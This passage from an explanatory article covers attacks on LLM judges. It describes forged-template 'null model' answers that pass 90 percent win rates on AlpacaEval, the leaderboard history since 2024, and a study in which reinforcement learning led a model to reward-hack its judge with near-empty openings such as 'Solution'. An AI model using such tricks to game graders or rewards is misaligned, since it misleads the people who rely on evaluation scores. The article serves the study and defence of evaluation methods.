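The null model is easy to detect, since a program only has to check for 805 identical answers. But the attack text can also follow a real answer. When Zheng and colleagues added it to GPT-3.5's answers, the win rate against both Llama judges started higher and eventually passed 90 percent. A benchmark's maintainers could still search for passages that recur across answers, but an attacker could have a language model reword the attack text each time.

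A more direct defense would be to remove the template's markers from every answer, or to change the markers at random so that an attacker can't predict them. Zheng and colleagues did not test either measure. Both would make the boundaries clearer, but a judge might still follow instructions inside an answer.

### The leaderboards since 2024

The researchers submitted their null model to AlpacaEval's public leaderboard. A maintainer asked whether they had used the benchmark's questions to find the text, and one of the researchers, xszheng2020 (2024), replied in *Add NullModel to AlpacaEval* that they had not. The maintainer also wrote that such an entry would normally be unacceptable but had some value as a warning. Convinced by the reply, the maintainer accepted the entry on October 23, 2024, on condition that its name included "adversarial" and that others could find the full text.

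According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, the null model still has the highest score on the official leaderboard, at 86.46 percent, and the leaderboard has not changed since December 27, 2024. The maintainers added GPT-4.1 as an optional judge in August 2025, but the published scores come from the old judge. Arena-Hard-Auto has had a larger update. SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto* lists 500 new difficult questions, 250 creative writing prompts, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges, and an option to control for style. Newer judges may resist the forgery better, but the new questions should make little difference because the attack doesn't depend on the questions. Style control targets features such as length, so it may not stop the attack either.

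There is little direct evidence on how well the attack works against judges from 2025 and 2026. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, adapted the idea to school science questions. They replaced students' answers with constant texts and had Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, grade them against a reference answer and a marking guide. The texts included persuasive claims and imitations of the scoring format. The model rejected more than 90 percent of the answers in every category. The result is encouraging, but Deng and colleagues did not optimize their texts against the judge, and the original attack had succeeded on the Llama judges only with the prefix search.

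No developer is known to have used a forged template to cheat on a leaderboard, but milder forms of gaming are easier to find. When Dubois and colleagues corrected AlpacaEval for length, the largest falls in rank were among open models trained on human preferences. The researchers consider this consistent with those models having exploited the judge's bias toward long answers, though it doesn't show that the developers intended this.

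In April 2025, a dispute arose over Chatbot Arena, where human voters rather than a language model judge the answers. Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customized to appeal to those voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Chatbot Arena's operators wrote that Meta should have made this clearer, and they changed their policies as a result. The model did answer the questions, so the dispute was about disclosure, not worthless text.

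### Near-empty answers that judges accept as correct

Training can also lead a model to exploit a judge's weakness, even when no one intends it to cheat. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model to solve problems with reinforcement learning. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, received the question, a reference answer and the model's response, and decided whether the response was correct. The model's reward was 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

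The run collapsed as the model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of openings such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge kept accepting them, although they contained no solution.

Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such responses on five sets of questions, three of them in mathematics. Some were openings like these, in several languages, and others were a single punctuation mark or a blank space. Every "yes" is an error, because a colon can't be the answer to an arithmetic problem. The table shows how often different judges made this error, first averaged over all responses and question sets, and then for the worst combination:

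| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Claude performed worst as a judge when the response to a high-school mathematics problem was a blank space. These errors are surprising because the judge is given the correct answer and only needs to check whether the response matches it.

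A plausible explanation is that an opening such as "Solution" prompts the judge to solve the problem itself and then compare its own solution with the reference. The judge would then be assessing the wrong text, as with the forged template, but here it would have written that text itself.

Two of Zhao and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation. Removing the question from the prompt, which makes the problem impossible to solve, cut Qwen2.5-72B's error rate on grade-school mathematics from 87.6 percent to zero. On a set of general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent, so there must be another cause. In the other experiment, the judge reasoned step by step five times and took a majority vote. The smaller Qwen model's average error rate rose from 12.6 to 40.4 percent, perhaps because reasoning gave it more chance to solve the problem, but the larger model's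 rate fell from 66.8 to 50.9 percent.

Deng and colleagues observed the suspected process directly in rare cases. Given only the word "solution", their grader reconstructed a correct justification from the reference answer and gave credit for it. The same Qwen model accepted "Solution" far more often in Zhao and colleagues' tests, between 69 and 91 percent of the time. Deng and colleagues' marking guide may have reduced the errors, since it gave the grader categories such as "irrelevant" in addition to right and wrong. The questions were also different, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

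Larger judges were not reliably safer. Within the Qwen family, the smallest model had the lowest error rate, but it was useless as a judge because it barely agreed with human graders. The error rate rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

To remedy this, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions by GPT-4o-mini, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They added them to 160,000 ordinary graded answers and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the whole set. The resulting judge accepted near-empty responses only 0.1 percent of the time and agreed closely with human graders (Cohen's kappa of 0.90).

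Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples, since a judge that other researchers had trained on those alone had an average error rate of 1.1 percent. Adding the fragments mainly reduced the worst-case error rate, from 11.5 to 2.9 percent. None of the ten test responses appeared among the fragments, so the judge had done more than memorize specific phrases. But Zhao and colleagues tested only short responses of this kind, and they note that phrases from the end of a solution, such as a claim to have checked the result, might also work.
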